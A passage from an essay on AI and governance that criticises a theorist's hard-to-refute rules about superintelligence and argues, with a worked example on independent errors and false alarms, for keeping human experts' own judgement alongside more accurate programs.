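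Her own theory could have this effect. If she is wrong about superintelligence and governments follow her, they will have no plan for a system that can outthink them. They will also be slow to discover the mistake, because her rules make the theory nearly impossible to refute. A society that adopted those rules would closely resemble the one whose officials refuse to look at the program's record.

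A better argument for preserving human judgement holds even if the programs are superior. Suppose a society faces 100 serious dangers, of which a program would miss 5 and human experts would miss 40. If the society takes a warning from either one seriously and their mistakes are independent, it misses only 2. The experts are much worse than the program, but they still catch 3 dangers the program misses. They can do this only if they reach their own conclusions. If they learn everything from the program and repeat its answers, the society misses 5 again.

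Listening to both causes more false alarms. If each wrongly raises the alarm over 10% of harmless things, a society that listens to both will react to 19% of them. Whether detecting 3 more dangers justifies the extra false alarms depends on how deadly the dangers are and how much harm each false alarm does.
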